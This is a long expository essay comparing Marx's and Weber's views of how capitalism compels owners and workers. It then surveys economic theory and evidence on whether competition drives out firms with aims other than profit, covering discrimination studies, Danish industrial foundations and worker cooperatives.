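The philosopher Karl Löwith compared Marx and Weber in his 1932 essay *Max Weber and Karl Marx*, which the sociologist Michael Löwy quotes at length in *Marx and Weber*, an article in the magazine New Politics. Löwith thought that both had seen the same reversal of means and ends. People set up businesses, offices and rules to meet their needs, but these become ends in themselves, and people have to adapt to what they created. In his view, Marx and Weber agreed on the problem but judged it differently, with Marx proposing a cure and Weber offering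 only a diagnosis.

Marx and Weber both describe people adapting to something humans created, but that description is very general. It covers a mill owner who cuts her costs because a rival has cut his price, and also a tax official who follows a regulation he thinks is silly. Marx's account of competition explains the mill owner's behavior in detail but doesn't apply to the tax official's.

Marx and Weber disagree less about the origins of capitalism than they seem to. Löwy contrasts Weber's religious explanation with Marx's account of "primitive accumulation", the violent process before capitalism proper in which landowners drove English peasants off the land, and European states and merchants plundered colonies and traded in slaves. Marx was mainly explaining where propertyless workers and large fortunes came from, whereas Weber was explaining why some people with modest fortunes never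 stopped working. A historian could accept both explanations. Löwy points out that Marx also noticed a connection between capitalism and English Puritanism, though he gave it much less weight than Weber did.

Both men think the system constrains owners as well as workers, but not equally. In *The Holy Family* (1845), Marx and Engels wrote that the propertied class and the workers suffer the same estrangement, but that the propertied class feels at ease in it and takes it for its own power. Weber's list of motives has a similar imbalance, since a worker who fails may go hungry while an owner who fails loses her capital. Weber also includes officials, who are caught in the system whether or not they own property. They are the main reason his cage covers more than Marx's compulsion does.

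Weber is also more definite than Marx that capitalism changes what people want. Marx is ambiguous about whether it changes owners, but clearer that it changes workers. He writes in *Capital* that the advance of capitalist production develops a working class that comes, by education, tradition and habit, to regard its conditions as self-evident laws of nature. He still expected workers to revolt, whereas Weber feared that people would settle into the system. The sociologist Derek Sayer judges that Weber's critique of capitalism as a life-denying force is in some ways sharper than Marx's. Löwy thinks this is exaggerated, because Weber ignores exploitation and supported German capitalism and its imperial ambitions.

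Marx and Weber disagree most over whether people can escape the compulsion. Marx thought that workers could take over the means of production and run them as a free association. Weber gave his answer in June 1918, in a lecture on socialism to Austro-Hungarian army officers in Vienna. He presented the socialist case fairly, explaining that socialists speak of the "domination of things over the human beings". A well-trained socialist, he said, blames the system rather than the individual employer, because the system constrains employer and worker alike. Weber had said nearly the same thing himself about masterless slavery.

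Weber did not accept Marx's remedy. Marx had emphasized that workers don't own the tools they use. Weber replied that soldiers don't own their weapons and university scientists don't own their laboratories, and that changing who owns the factories would not end this separation. He argued that modern production needs specialists and managers, so if the state took over the mills, officials would run them. He saw the dictatorship of the official advancing, not that of the worker.

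A year earlier Weber had argued that the lives of workers in Prussia's state-owned mines and railways did not differ noticeably from those of workers in large private companies, except that the state's workers were less free because they had no other power to turn to. In an economy with private firms, he argued, state officials and business managers at least hold each other in check. If private capital were abolished, the state bureaucracy would rule alone. Baehr reports him saying that abolishing private capital would not break the steel shell of modern industrial work.

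Weber also objected that planners without market prices could not find a satisfactory common measure of costs. If they had to choose between a mill that uses more coal and one that uses more labour, they could count the tons and the hours, but they would need such a measure to tell which mill is cheaper. They might still distribute goods more fairly, and Weber didn't deny that people could reasonably prefer this, but planning would make the economy less formally rational.

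Löwy replies that Weber never took seriously the possibility of democratic control over production. He thinks Weber saw the rule of calculation and bureaucracy but missed the rule of exchange value, the pressure on everything to earn money in the market. This answers the Prussian example well. The state's mines sold coal in the same economy as private ones, so their managers had reason to copy private methods, and the example can't show what work would be like without the market. Löwy's reply answers the point about officials less well. A democratic assembly of a million textile workers would still need people to order the cotton and schedule the trains, and Löwy doesn't explain how it would control them.

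Followers of both Marx and Weber can cite the Soviet Union. It had no private capitalists, yet it built factories at great speed under the direction of officials, much as Weber would have expected. The Marxist Tony Cliff argued that it accumulated because it was in military competition with richer states, like a single firm with dangerous rivals. If he was right, the compulsion Marx described now came from the arms race instead of the market. But Cliff's argument is compatible with Weber's view that officials would be in charge.

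Weber expected no way out of capitalism, so he looked for improvements within it. Sokoll (2020), in *Leichen im Keller*, considers this the main political difference between him and Marx. Both wanted to understand capitalism as the decisive power of modern life, but Marx sought to overcome it and Weber to reform it. In a letter that Darmon cites, Weber opposed the way heavy industry treated its workers in Pittsburgh, the Saar and Silesia, and defended effective strikes, because he wanted to live in a country of citizens and not of serfs. Unlike moral appeals, strikes put financial pressure on employers.

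### Evidence that could separate them

Much of the possible evidence would fit both Marx and Weber. If a mill's workers bought and ran it, both would expect them to watch their costs as closely as the old owner had. Marx says in the third volume of Capital that workers in such a co-operative become their own capitalist. So a co-operative that cuts its members' pay to survive doesn't favor either account over the other.

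Weber's question about the mines could help decide between him and Marx if it were applied to an enterprise with no rivals, such as a state railway that faces no competition and no demand for a profit. If the railway's hours, discipline and pace of work stay close to those of a private line that faces both, that favours Weber's view that large organisations and machines constrain people. If the work becomes markedly easier, or if it was already easier and gets harder when a competitor arrives, that favours Marx.

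Just as Weber wanted to study workers who could change tasks without losing pay, it is useful to study owners who could stop accumulating without losing anything that matters. Suppose a mill owner receives an offer for her mill that would make her rich for life. If she accepts and funds the hospital, her earlier reinvestment looks like compulsion. If she refuses, or sells and immediately starts another business, she evidently wants to be in business. But she may have already wanted that at eighteen, in which case running the mill didn't give her the desire.

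It would be better to compare people who did not choose whether to become owners. Suppose that in many families, two sisters with similar ambitions draw lots for their father's mill, and the loser becomes a doctor. Twenty years later, a researcher asks each sister what she would do with a large legacy. If the mill owners wanted to expand a business far more often than the doctors did, Weber would have good evidence for the shell. If the answers were alike, the owners would have kept their own wishes through twenty years of competition, and the cage would be the better image.

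## Does competition select for owners who care only about profit?

If a woman who runs a mill wants growth more than her sister, a doctor, does, running the mill may have changed her. When owners in an actual trade want growth, the reason may instead be that competition has driven out those who wanted other things. Economists study this as *market selection*, in which some firms and investors survive and grow while others shrink, whatever their intentions.

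Several economists have argued that competition favours firms that maximise profit, and others have since analysed the argument mathematically. The owners who outgrow their rivals usually earn more on their capital and reinvest more of their earnings. Many of them care about profit, but an owner who wants profit in order to spend it can lose to a frugal owner who is committed to a cause.

### Survival without a motive

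In the 1940s, critics complained that economists assumed firms maximise profit when no manager knows enough to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian agreed with the critics about managers but thought economists could do without the assumption. He argued that only firms that make a profit survive, whatever their owners' reasons for acting as they did.

He imagines thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road it is can predict where cars will still be moving next week, even though none of the drivers planned anything. If the petrol stations move to another road, different drivers will keep going, even though no driver has changed course.

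The same can happen when wages rise. Suppose every businessman tells a researcher that he will go on employing as many people as before. Firms that happen to use less labour now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive. The average firm ends up using less labour because these firms displace others, even though no firm has been pressed to change its conduct and none has adjusted.

Alchian argues that to survive, a firm only has to make some profit, not the most it could, and do better than its actual rivals. He compares this to a race in which all the runners loaf and the fastest still wins. If every mill owner in a trade gives away a tenth of her profit, that doesn't endanger any of them.

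He also warns against inferring too much from a firm's survival. The mathematician Émile Borel imagined two million Parisians tossing coins in pairs, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss lost the lead. After ten years of eight-hour days, at one toss a second, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may have been lucky in the same way, so we can infer little about its policies from its age.

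Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, made the stronger claim that a business whose behaviour is consistent with informed profit maximisation will "prosper and acquire resources with which to expand", while any other will lose resources and can survive only if it gets more from outside. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit. This doesn't follow from Alchian's comparison of competition to a race, because firms that fall short of maximum profit can survive until a better competitor appears. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote a 1951 argument by Stephen Enke that supplies the missing step. Enke argued that where firms actively compete, only those that have almost or completely optimised will earn the normal profit they need to survive. He made an exception for isolated monopolies.

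### An employer who pays to discriminate

Gary Becker applied this reasoning to one costly aim, discrimination, in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Taste For* defines an employer as having a *taste for discrimination* if he would pay to keep his distance from members of some group. Becker treated this taste like any other preference, so his model applies equally well to an employer who would pay for something admirable.

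Suppose two groups of spinners are equally good at the work, but so many employers avoid one group that its members earn 18 shillings a week while the others earn 20. If an employer of a hundred spinners refuses to hire from the lower-paid group, he pays £10 a week, or £520 a year, more than he needs to. A rival without the prejudice saves that money. According to teaching material from the Open University, the unprejudiced firms then hire more workers and produce more, the price of the product falls, and the prejudiced firm can no longer cover its costs.

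Economists have since tested this prediction, but even in theory prejudice can survive competition in several ways. As the unprejudiced firms hire more spinners from the shunned group, they push up the 18-shilling wage. If they end up employing the whole group at 20 shillings, the wage gap disappears, and the prejudiced employer can go on refusing to hire from the group indefinitely at no extra cost.

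Prejudice would also survive if every employer felt it equally, because none would undercut the others. The encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic* says that the amount of discrimination depends partly on differences between employers and on how much competition there is in the product market. An employer also loses nothing by going along with prejudiced customers. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains that customers who want to avoid black employees will pay higher prices to do so, in effect subsidising the discrimination.

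### Winter's objections

Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what would have to be true for Friedman's conclusion to follow. One requirement is something like heredity. Suppose a firm chooses the most profitable policy this year by luck and picks again at random next year. Its profits may make it larger, but it is no more likely than any other firm to choose well again, so good policies don't become more common. Alchian had suggested that imitation plays the role of heredity in business. Imitation helps, but imitators copy what they can see of a successful firm, which may not be what made it successful.

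For competition to select for owners who care only about profit, profitable firms must also grow at the expense of the others. An owner who earns the most profit in her trade but spends it all on a house takes no customers from her rivals. Friedman assumed that a business with more resources would expand, but that depends on what its owner wants.

Winter and Richard Nelson later added that the ranking of policies by profit may change with market conditions. A mill that keeps large stocks of cotton does well when cotton prices are rising and badly when they are falling. A firm whose policy would be the most profitable at today's prices may therefore have already gone out of business when prices were different.

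Winter accepted that competition can select for profit maximisers. He and Nelson built a model in which they take over, assuming that prices stay fixed, every firm can use the same technology and firms fund their growth from their own profits.

### Two owners over a hundred years

The mill owner and her rival each start with £10,000 and earn 10 per cent a year. He reinvests everything. She gives 3 of the 10 percentage points to a hospital, which is £300 in the first year, and reinvests the other 7. For now, the example assumes that neither has living expenses.

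| | Growth per year | After 25 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival who reinvests everything | 10% | £108,000 | £138 million |
| Mill owner who gives away 3 points | 7% | £54,000 | £8.7 million |
| Rival who spends 5 points on himself | 5% | £34,000 | £1.3 million |

After 25 years she is about 5.4 times richer than when she began and has given the hospital £19,000, but her share of their joint wealth has fallen from half to a third. After a hundred years it is about 6 per cent. Her share will keep falling towards zero while her fortune keeps growing, and nothing ever forces her to stop giving.

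The loss of share still matters to the hospital. At the start, it receives 15 per cent of the two owners' combined profits. After a hundred years it receives less than 2 per cent, although neither owner has changed their mind.

### From a smaller share to ruin

The example leaves out the effect of output on prices. It assumes both owners keep earning 10 per cent however many spindles they install, but in a real trade the extra yarn would push the price down, as in Becker's model. If the return on a well-run mill fell to 2 per cent, the owner who gives away 3 points would shrink, but she could cut the gift to 1 point and still grow a little.

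The owner is at greater risk if her cause is the ten-hour day, because a shorter day raises the cost of making yarn, whereas a gift only comes out of profit. Suppose the shorter day reduces her return on capital by the same 3 percentage points. When her rivals earn 2 per cent, she loses 1 per cent of her capital a year, and would still take about 69 years to lose half of it. If the price of yarn falls so far that her rivals only break even, she loses 3 per cent a year and half is gone in about 23 years. A bank that wants its loan back could put her out of business much sooner.

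So falling prices can ruin an owner who would otherwise only lose market share, and they do so faster when her costly aim is part of how the firm produces. A smaller share can also be dangerous in itself if large mills have lower costs than small ones. After 25 years her rival may buy a £60,000 machine that she can't afford, which would put her in the position of the old-fashioned producers in Marx's cost-cutting example.

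An owner who ruins a rival need not be maximising profit. Suppose two firms share a market and make £100 each. One floods the market, which reduces its own profit to £80 and its rival's to £50. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls it "spiteful" for a firm to hurt itself in order to hurt a rival more, and shows that because of such behaviour, profit maximisers are not necessarily the best survivors when firms have market power. There is less scope for this in a trade with many small firms, since no single firm can move the price much.

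### Patience and greed

If the rival still cares only about himself but spends 5 points a year on living well, his capital grows at 5 per cent a year and hers at 7. She then has 62 per cent of their joint wealth after 25 years and 87 per cent after a hundred. He earns the same rate of return and gives nothing away, but she comes to own most of the market because he spends more on himself than she spends on the hospital.

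She outgrows him only because she spends nothing on herself. If she also took 3 points for herself, she would grow at only 4 per cent and fall behind him. Giving to a cause still slows her growth, so to outgrow her rival she has to spend less on herself than he does, by more than the amount she gives. But his spending on himself slows his growth just as much as giving the same amount would.

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), Lawrence Blume and David Easley prove a general version of this. They measure an owner's patience by a discount factor, β. If she values a given enjoyment next year at 95 per cent of what she would value it at today, her β is 0.95. R is what she gets back next year for each extra pound she puts into the business, so a return of 10 per cent makes R 1.10. Survival depends on the product βR. If an owner's βR stays below a rival's by a steady margin,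 her share of the trade's capital and the amount she consumes both shrink towards zero.

Suppose the ten-hour day reduces the mill owner's return to 7 per cent while her rival earns 10, but her β is 0.99 and his is 0.95. Multiplying β by the gross return gives about 1.059 for her and 1.045 for him. With one convenient kind of preference, which Blume and Easley use in their examples, an owner's capital grows by exactly this factor each year. If the two started with equal capital, she would have about four-fifths of the total after a hundred years, even though his mill is more profitable throughout.

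The theorem follows from how owners choose between spending a pound now and leaving it in the business. A pound left in the business gives an owner R pounds to spend next year, which she discounts by a factor of β. The higher her βR, the more she postpones spending, and the faster her spending grows relative to that of an owner with a lower βR. An extra pound means less to people as they spend more, so over time it means more and more to the owner with the lower βR relative to the other. It can't become worthless to the owner with the higher βR, because the economy produces only so much for him to consume. Its value to the owner with the lower βR must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if she has almost nothing left to spend.

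The losing owner chooses each step on that path. She prefers to have more now and less later, and that is what she gets. Blume and Easley still describe her as driven out of the market, but if she knew what she was doing, it is hard to see her as a victim.

How owners like to spend their money doesn't affect whether they survive. A miser and a lover of racehorses who are equally patient and earn the same return will both survive or both vanish. But if two owners are equally patient and one earns a consistently higher return, that owner drives out the other, which is most of what Friedman argued.

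The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that owners live forever or belong to families whose patience never changes, that they foresee prices correctly, and that luck plays no part. Each owner can invest only in her own firm and can't borrow, and doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output. There is an exception when owners sell different goods. If two equally patient owners are each the only maker of some good, neither can disappear, because the price of her good would rise without limit as her firm shrank.

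Blume and Easley also found a case that supports Nelson and Winter's worry about changing conditions. In it, four firms make shirts and collars from the same cotton, and people want about as many collars as shirts. The first firm makes mostly shirts, the second makes mostly collars, and the third and fourth make a mixture and waste some cotton. For instance, the fourth gets 0.3 units of shirts and 0.7 of collars from a unit of cotton, while splitting that unit between the first two firms could give 0.335 and 0.73.

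Two efficient firms, one making shirts and the other collars, can lose everything while two wasteful firms survive, even though everyone is equally patient. This happens if buyers are unwilling enough to accept more of one good in place of the other. When the shirt firm grows a little too large, the price of shirts collapses and the firm takes a heavy loss. The collar firm has the same problem a year later. A newcomer using the shirt firm's method also fails, even if it starts with a third of all the capital. The example is somewhat contrived, but it refutes the claim that competition always favours the efficient firm.

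### Accurate beliefs

Real owners don't foresee prices, and some guess better than others. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied investors who disagree about an uncertain future and can bet on every possible event, which economists call having *complete markets*. They found that only investors' patience and beliefs, not their attitudes to risk, determine who survives in the end.

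Suppose a good and a bad cotton harvest are equally likely each year. One investor knows this and divides her money equally between claims that pay in good years and claims that pay in bad ones. A second believes that 70 per cent of harvests are good and divides his money 70 to 30. The ratio of his wealth to hers is multiplied by 1.4 in a good year and by 0.6 in a bad one, so after one of each it is 84 per cent of what it was. If they started with equal wealth, he has about 1.3 per cent as much as she does after 25 good and 25 bad years.

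The general proof uses a similar idea. The second investor is certain that, over a long enough time, about 70 per cent of harvests will be good. He therefore sees no point in owning anything in a future where only half are good, and sells his claims on such futures to buy more in the ones he expects. Half the harvests then turn out good, and he is left with nothing because he has sold his claims on that future.

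Patience can make up for his mistake. If he leaves 99 per cent of his wealth invested each year and she leaves only 90 per cent, he still gains on her by about 0.8 per cent a year and eventually owns nearly everything. An owner whose aims cost her money can presumably make up for it in the same way by forecasting more accurately than her rivals.

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) sets out the assumptions behind the result: investors live for ever, the economy's total output never grows beyond a fixed limit, and people can buy a claim on every possible event. The last assumption is the least realistic, and the result can fail without it. In their 2007 survey, Blume and Easley describe overly optimistic investors who bid up an asset's price. Sensible investors respond by saving less and spending more now, which is reasonable at those prices, and the optimists end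 up with the wealth.

### How a profit maximiser goes bankrupt

Bad luck can also ruin an owner who has made no mistakes. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner proved that a firm whose owner maximises profit is certain to fail eventually, while other firms have a chance of lasting for ever.

Profit here means the money that owners and investors can expect to take out of the firm over its life, with later payments counting for less. A firm's earnings vary randomly, and it goes bankrupt if its capital falls to zero. The owner decides how much to take out. Money left in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but each further pound adds less protection than the one before, and beyond a certain point she would rather have the pound. The best policy is therefore to take nothing out while capital is below that point and to take out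 any excess above it.

Suppose that level is £5,000. The firm never has more than £5,000 to fall back on, however well it does. Losses that large are unlikely in any given stretch of years, but they are always possible, and over a long enough time they will happen. Dutta and Radner prove that the average time until they do is finite.

Suppose another owner has average earnings of £1,000 a year and takes out a steady £700. Her capital tends to grow by £300 a year, so if she survives the early years, a ruinous run of losses becomes less and less likely. For a firm with average yearly earnings m, steady withdrawals w, starting capital y and a variance of yearly earnings s, the chance of surviving for ever is 1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s], if w is less than m. If her earnings typically vary by £2,000 either side of the average, s is 4,000,000. She then has a 53 per cent chance of never going bankrupt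 if she starts with £5,000, and a 78 per cent chance if she starts with £10,000. These chances are the same whether she keeps the £700 or gives it to a hospital.

Dutta and Radner argue that investors will back an owner who makes less for them than she could, provided her business is better than the alternatives. If investors can get £1.20 for each pound elsewhere and her business could return £1.50, she can promise them £1.20 and do as she likes with the difference. Only the owners of firms that can barely attract funding have to maximise profit. As new firms start up year after year, profit maximisers keep failing while some of the others never do, so in the long run almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximisers. Dutta and Radner accept that competition selects for profit maximisers in one case, where anybody can copy the most productive firm at once and in unlimited numbers,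 since investors would then fund only copies whose owners maximise.

Dutta and Radner's result depends on several other assumptions. Returns have to diminish as a firm's capital grows, and refinancing has to be too expensive to save a failing firm every time. The model also leaves out takeovers, and Dutta and Radner allow that the threat of one might restrain owners from building up spare capital, because a firm with a lot of it is a tempting target. Nor does the model include competition for customers, so the owners in it never face a rival who cuts prices.

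Their proof also concerns the number of firms, not their wealth. They mention a model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which owners intent on survival come to outnumber the profit maximisers, but the few profit maximisers who remain hold most of the wealth. "Eventually" could also be a very long time. If a firm that pays out everything above £5,000 takes two centuries to go bankrupt, its rivals gain little from its failure.

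The owners who survive in Dutta and Radner's model needn't be generous. They survive because they leave more money in the business than profit maximisation calls for, which is closer to Marx's idea of accumulation than profit maximisation is. An owner who maximises profit in the economists' sense will at some point take the money out and enjoy it. So economists who ask whether competition selects for profit maximisers have a different kind of owner in mind from the one Marx says competition compels to accumulate.

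### What the strong claim needs

The strong claim is that competition will leave only owners who care about nothing but profit. Suppose there are such owners, and that they are as patient and as well informed as everyone else. The claim still needs five conditions:

- The other owners' aims have to be costly. If the mill owner's cause took 0.3 points of her return instead of 3, she would still have about 43 per cent of the joint wealth after a hundred years. An aim that customers are happy to pay for may cost her nothing.
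- There has to be little slack, meaning profit above the minimum that an owner must reinvest to keep up with her rivals. A better site, a loyal clientele or a method that others can't copy can all create slack.
- Policies have to be heritable, in the sense that a firm keeps its policy as it grows and as it passes to new owners. Suppose that after 25 years the mill owner's daughter reinvests everything and her rival's son takes up the hospital. After another 25 years the two families are equally rich again, with about £588,000 each.
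- Selection needs enough time, with conditions staying much the same. A cause that costs 3 points takes 25 years to reduce an owner's share from a half to a third, and in that time a new machine or a new law may change which policies are costly.
- Nobody may keep the losing firms going with outside funds.

Friedman recognised the last condition himself when he allowed that outside money could keep a failing business alive. Blume and Easley show in their paper on firms that competition has nothing to select if all investors foresee returns correctly, because nobody funds the less profitable firms and they never open. One might have expected investors to speed selection up by moving their money to the most profitable firms, since Friedman also thought that businesses which fit his hypothesis would attract resources.

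If investors disagree, a firm's survival depends on its backers' survival. In one example, an investor who always expects the prices of an efficient economy competes with one who always puts an eighth of his money into an inferior technology. The first investor takes over only if he starts with more than 99.94 per cent of the wealth. Otherwise the second keeps a substantial share indefinitely, and the inferior firm never runs out of money. The second investor is mistaken about what the firm will earn, but an investor who knew that the mill owner's ten-hour day lowered her return, and who wanted her spinners to have it anyway, could keep her in business in the same way.

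## Are firms with aims other than profit driven out of business?

In theory, a loyal investor can keep the mill owner's ten-hour day going, and a fall in the price of yarn can end it. To find out how often costly aims ruin actual firms, a researcher has to know what the owners want and what it costs them, which few owners write down. Prejudice is easier to study than most aims because an employer who pays extra to avoid hiring women or black workers leaves evidence in his payroll.

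### American banks after deregulation

Until the 1970s, most American states restricted where banks could open branches, so many banks faced little competition. Over the next 25 years, the states lifted these restrictions at different times. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, used the differences in timing to study how competition affected wages. They compared the change in bank employees' wages in a state that deregulated with the change in other workers' wages there, and then made the same comparison in states that had not deregulated. This removes the effects of national trends and of anything that affected all workers in one state.

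After deregulation, men's wages in banking fell by about 12 per cent and women's by 3 per cent. If a man had earned $40,000 and a woman $30,000, his pay would have fallen to $35,200 and hers to $29,100, so she would have gone from earning 75 per cent of his pay to 83 per cent. Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, reports that women's share of managerial jobs in banks rose by about 4 percentage points.

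Black and Strahan conclude that the protected banks had been sharing their profits with their staff, and with men most of all. Competition reduced both the favouritism and everyone's pay. A banker who liked to pay his staff well would have come under the same pressure as one who liked to employ men.

The figures cover wages and jobs, not who owned the banks. They would be the same whether a prejudiced banker kept his bank and promoted more women, which would be pressure on conduct, or sold it to someone who promoted them, which would be displacement. Prejudice may not have been the cause, since men could have been better placed to bargain for a share of the profits.

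Black reports a similar result from her study of manufacturing with Elizabeth Brainerd. In industries that a few large firms had dominated before imports arrived, a rise of 10 percentage points in the import share narrowed the unexplained gap between men's and women's pay by about 6.6 per cent, compared with industries that had been competitive all along. More recently, Li, in *Bank Competition and Entrepreneurial Gaps*, found that the deregulation of banking across state lines between 1994 and 2021 narrowed gender and racial gaps in starting businesses, partly because discrimination in finance fell. These studies also show that firms changed what they did, but not whether the owners changed.

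### Do discriminating firms shrink or close?

Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, looked directly for evidence that competition displaces firms that discriminate. They matched census records of workers to 3,089 American manufacturing plants and compared each plant's profits with the share of women it employed. Among plants with a large share of their industry's output, those with ten percentage points more women had a profit rate about 1.6 points higher. Among the other plants, they found no clear relationship. This fits Becker's model, in which only firms sheltered from competition can keep giving up profit to indulge a prejudice.

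If competition were driving out employers that discriminate against women, the large plants that employed more women should have grown faster over the following years, and those that employed few should have changed hands more often. Hellerstein and colleagues found no significant sign of either between 1990 and 1995, but their estimates are too imprecise to settle the question. When plants are compared within narrow industries, the data are consistent with a plant whose share of women was ten percentage points higher growing anywhere from nearly 5 percentage points less to nearly 4 points more over the five years.

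Five years is also a short time. Over that period, the mill owner's gifts to the hospital would have reduced her share of the two owners' combined wealth only from 50 to about 47 per cent. Hellerstein and colleagues had only one year's record of each plant's workforce, so they couldn't tell whether the discriminators had changed their hiring.

New firms are more fragile, so selection should be easier to see among them. In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, the economists Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner (2010) followed 29,935 firms that started up in Austria between 1978 and 2003. They compared the share of women in each firm's first-year workforce with the average for its industry. Firms in the lowest quarter on this measure closed about 18 months sooner than firms in the middle, a large gap given that the typical firm lasted a little over six years. Firms with higher shares of women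 than the middle group lasted about as long as that group.

The firms that began with very few women and survived for five years also hired more women over time. So Weber and Zulehner found both displacement and changed behaviour in the same data. The evidence for changed behaviour is weaker, because part of the increase may be chance. A firm with six employees might have no women in its first year because only men applied, and its next few hires would probably bring it closer to the average whatever its owner thought of women.

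A low share of women is also not a direct measure of prejudice. It might reflect old-fashioned technology or poor management, either of which could close a firm by itself. Weber and Zulehner tried to address this by using differences in the supply of female applicants, and they conclude that even an unprejudiced firm is more likely to close if it ends up hiring mostly men. If that is right, firms closed because of the cost of hiring mostly men, whatever their motive, much as in Alchian's story of the travellers from Chicago. But these estimates are less precise than the main ones.

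The sociologist Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, used a better measure. In 2004 she and her colleagues had sent teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, to apply in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York. The men had equivalent invented CVs. White applicants got a job offer or a call back in 31 per cent of cases and black applicants in 15 per cent. Six years later, after the financial crisis, Pager traced 139 of the employers in a business directory. Of those that had discriminated against the black applicant, 36 per cent had closed, compared with 17 per cent of the others.

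The gap is large but based on very few firms. Of the 33 that discriminated, 12 closed, compared with 18 of the 106 others. If four of those 12 had survived, the discriminators' closure rate would have been 24 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Pager doesn't claim that discrimination closed the businesses. An employer who hires on gut feeling may choose suppliers and loans the same way, and those choices could have closed the firm.

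There is fair evidence that firms which discriminate tend to close sooner, especially when they are new or times are hard, but discrimination persists. A quarter of the employers in Pager's sample turned away the black applicant in a city full of competing businesses, nearly fifty years after Becker published his theory. Weber and Zulehner offer one explanation: new prejudiced employers keep arriving. A costly aim can remain common even if owners who hold it fail, as long as other people keep starting firms with it.

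### Companies that belong to foundations

Some owners declare their aims in a legal document. One such owner is the *industrial foundation*, a non-profit institution that controls a business, usually because the founder gave it his shares. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) describes these foundations as having no owners or members, so nobody can make money by selling the foundation. They are most common in Denmark, where they control Carlsberg, Maersk and Novo Nordisk.

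Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with about 50,000 others, using records from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that 30 per cent of the foundation-owned companies survive beyond the age of 40, against 10 per cent of the rest.

Most of that gap could come from *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a group only by the members that survived. Suppose a hundred people start companies and sixty fail within twenty years. If ten of the forty remaining founders then give their companies to foundations, every foundation-owned company will have lasted at least twenty years, even if foundation ownership does nothing to help companies survive.

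Thomsen and colleagues recognised the problem and looked separately at companies that had reached the age of 30. By 60, about 80 per cent of the ordinary companies in this group had disappeared, but only 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison is better but still biased, because a foundation that receives a company from its founder at age 50 can't have kept it alive between 30 and 50.

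Another comparison covers only the years in the records. Among companies of similar size, industry and profitability, those with a foundation had about a third lower odds of closing or merging. But the difference from family firms was too small to distinguish from zero, so having a committed owner may matter more than having a charitable one. Founders also choose foundation ownership for companies they think it will suit, which Thomsen and colleagues say could explain part of the result. Nine industrial foundations, which had an interest in the findings, helped pay for the research, as Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in a correction, *Corrigendum*.

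The accounts of foundation-owned companies suggest that they last because they have more capital to absorb losses, like the longest-lived firms in Dutta and Radner's model. After allowing for size, industry and profits, they financed about 11 percentage points more of their assets with owners' money, rather than debt, than other companies did. These foundations still accumulate capital, though not for anyone's personal enrichment.

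Foundation-owned companies don't appear to be less profitable than others. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found that the foundation-owned companies among Denmark's 300 largest did slightly better than the rest between 1982 and 1992. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, studied listed companies around the world. They matched each foundation-owned company with others of similar size in the same industry and followed 296 companies between 2001 and 2020. The foundation-owned companies earned at least as much on their assets, and investors valued them at least as highly.

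This sample includes only stock-market companies, which are already successful, so it leaves out foundation-owned businesses that failed while they were small. Several foundations also paid for the research. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of studies from Europe and the United States, reaches a similar conclusion but warns that success depends on good governance, which is not guaranteed.

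It is less clear that these companies have kept a costly aim. Most industrial foundations aim above all to preserve the company, so competition and the charter both give managers reason to keep it competitive. The foundation's charity usually comes out of profits the company has already made, like the mill owner's gift to the hospital, and doesn't raise the price of the beer or the insulin.

There is some evidence that foundation-owned companies have aims other than profit. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Research* summary of a related study, listed companies with foundation owners had better environmental and social ratings than comparable companies between 2003 and 2020. But the ratings don't show what the better conduct cost, and it may even have paid for itself. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies did particularly well in industries such as life sciences,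 where outsiders find it hard to judge quality. A patient can't test a drug before taking it, and may prefer to buy from a company whose owner has less to gain by cheating. If such trust raises profits, a purely selfish owner would want it too, and we can't tell from the company's survival whether firms with costly aims can withstand competition.

### Worker cooperatives

Members of a worker cooperative own the firm and choose its managers. They generally want secure jobs and a say in running it as well as an income, and meeting these wishes might be expensive. Cooperatives are rare in every market economy, which many economists have taken as a sign that they fail.

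In *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?* (2014), the economist Gabriel Burdín used social security records to follow Uruguay's worker-managed and conventional firms from 1997 to 2009, a period that included a severe economic crisis in 2002. After leaving out the smallest firms and adjusting for the lower taxes that cooperatives pay, he found that a worker-managed firm was about 30 per cent less likely to close than a conventional firm of the same age.

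In *What Do We Really Know About Worker Co-operatives?* (2016), Virginie Pérotin reviewed research from Europe, the United States and Latin America and similarly concluded that cooperatives survive at least as well as other firms and are at least as productive. On this evidence, cooperatives are rare because people seldom start them. Members may have little money to put in, and a worker whose savings and job are in the same firm risks losing both.

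The comparison is also weaker because few people start cooperatives. If only the most determined groups with the best plans get as far as opening, their firms should outlast the average business for that reason alone. A firm can also stop being a cooperative without closing. Its members may hire employees who never become members, or sell the firm to an investor, and a study that counts only closures will miss both.

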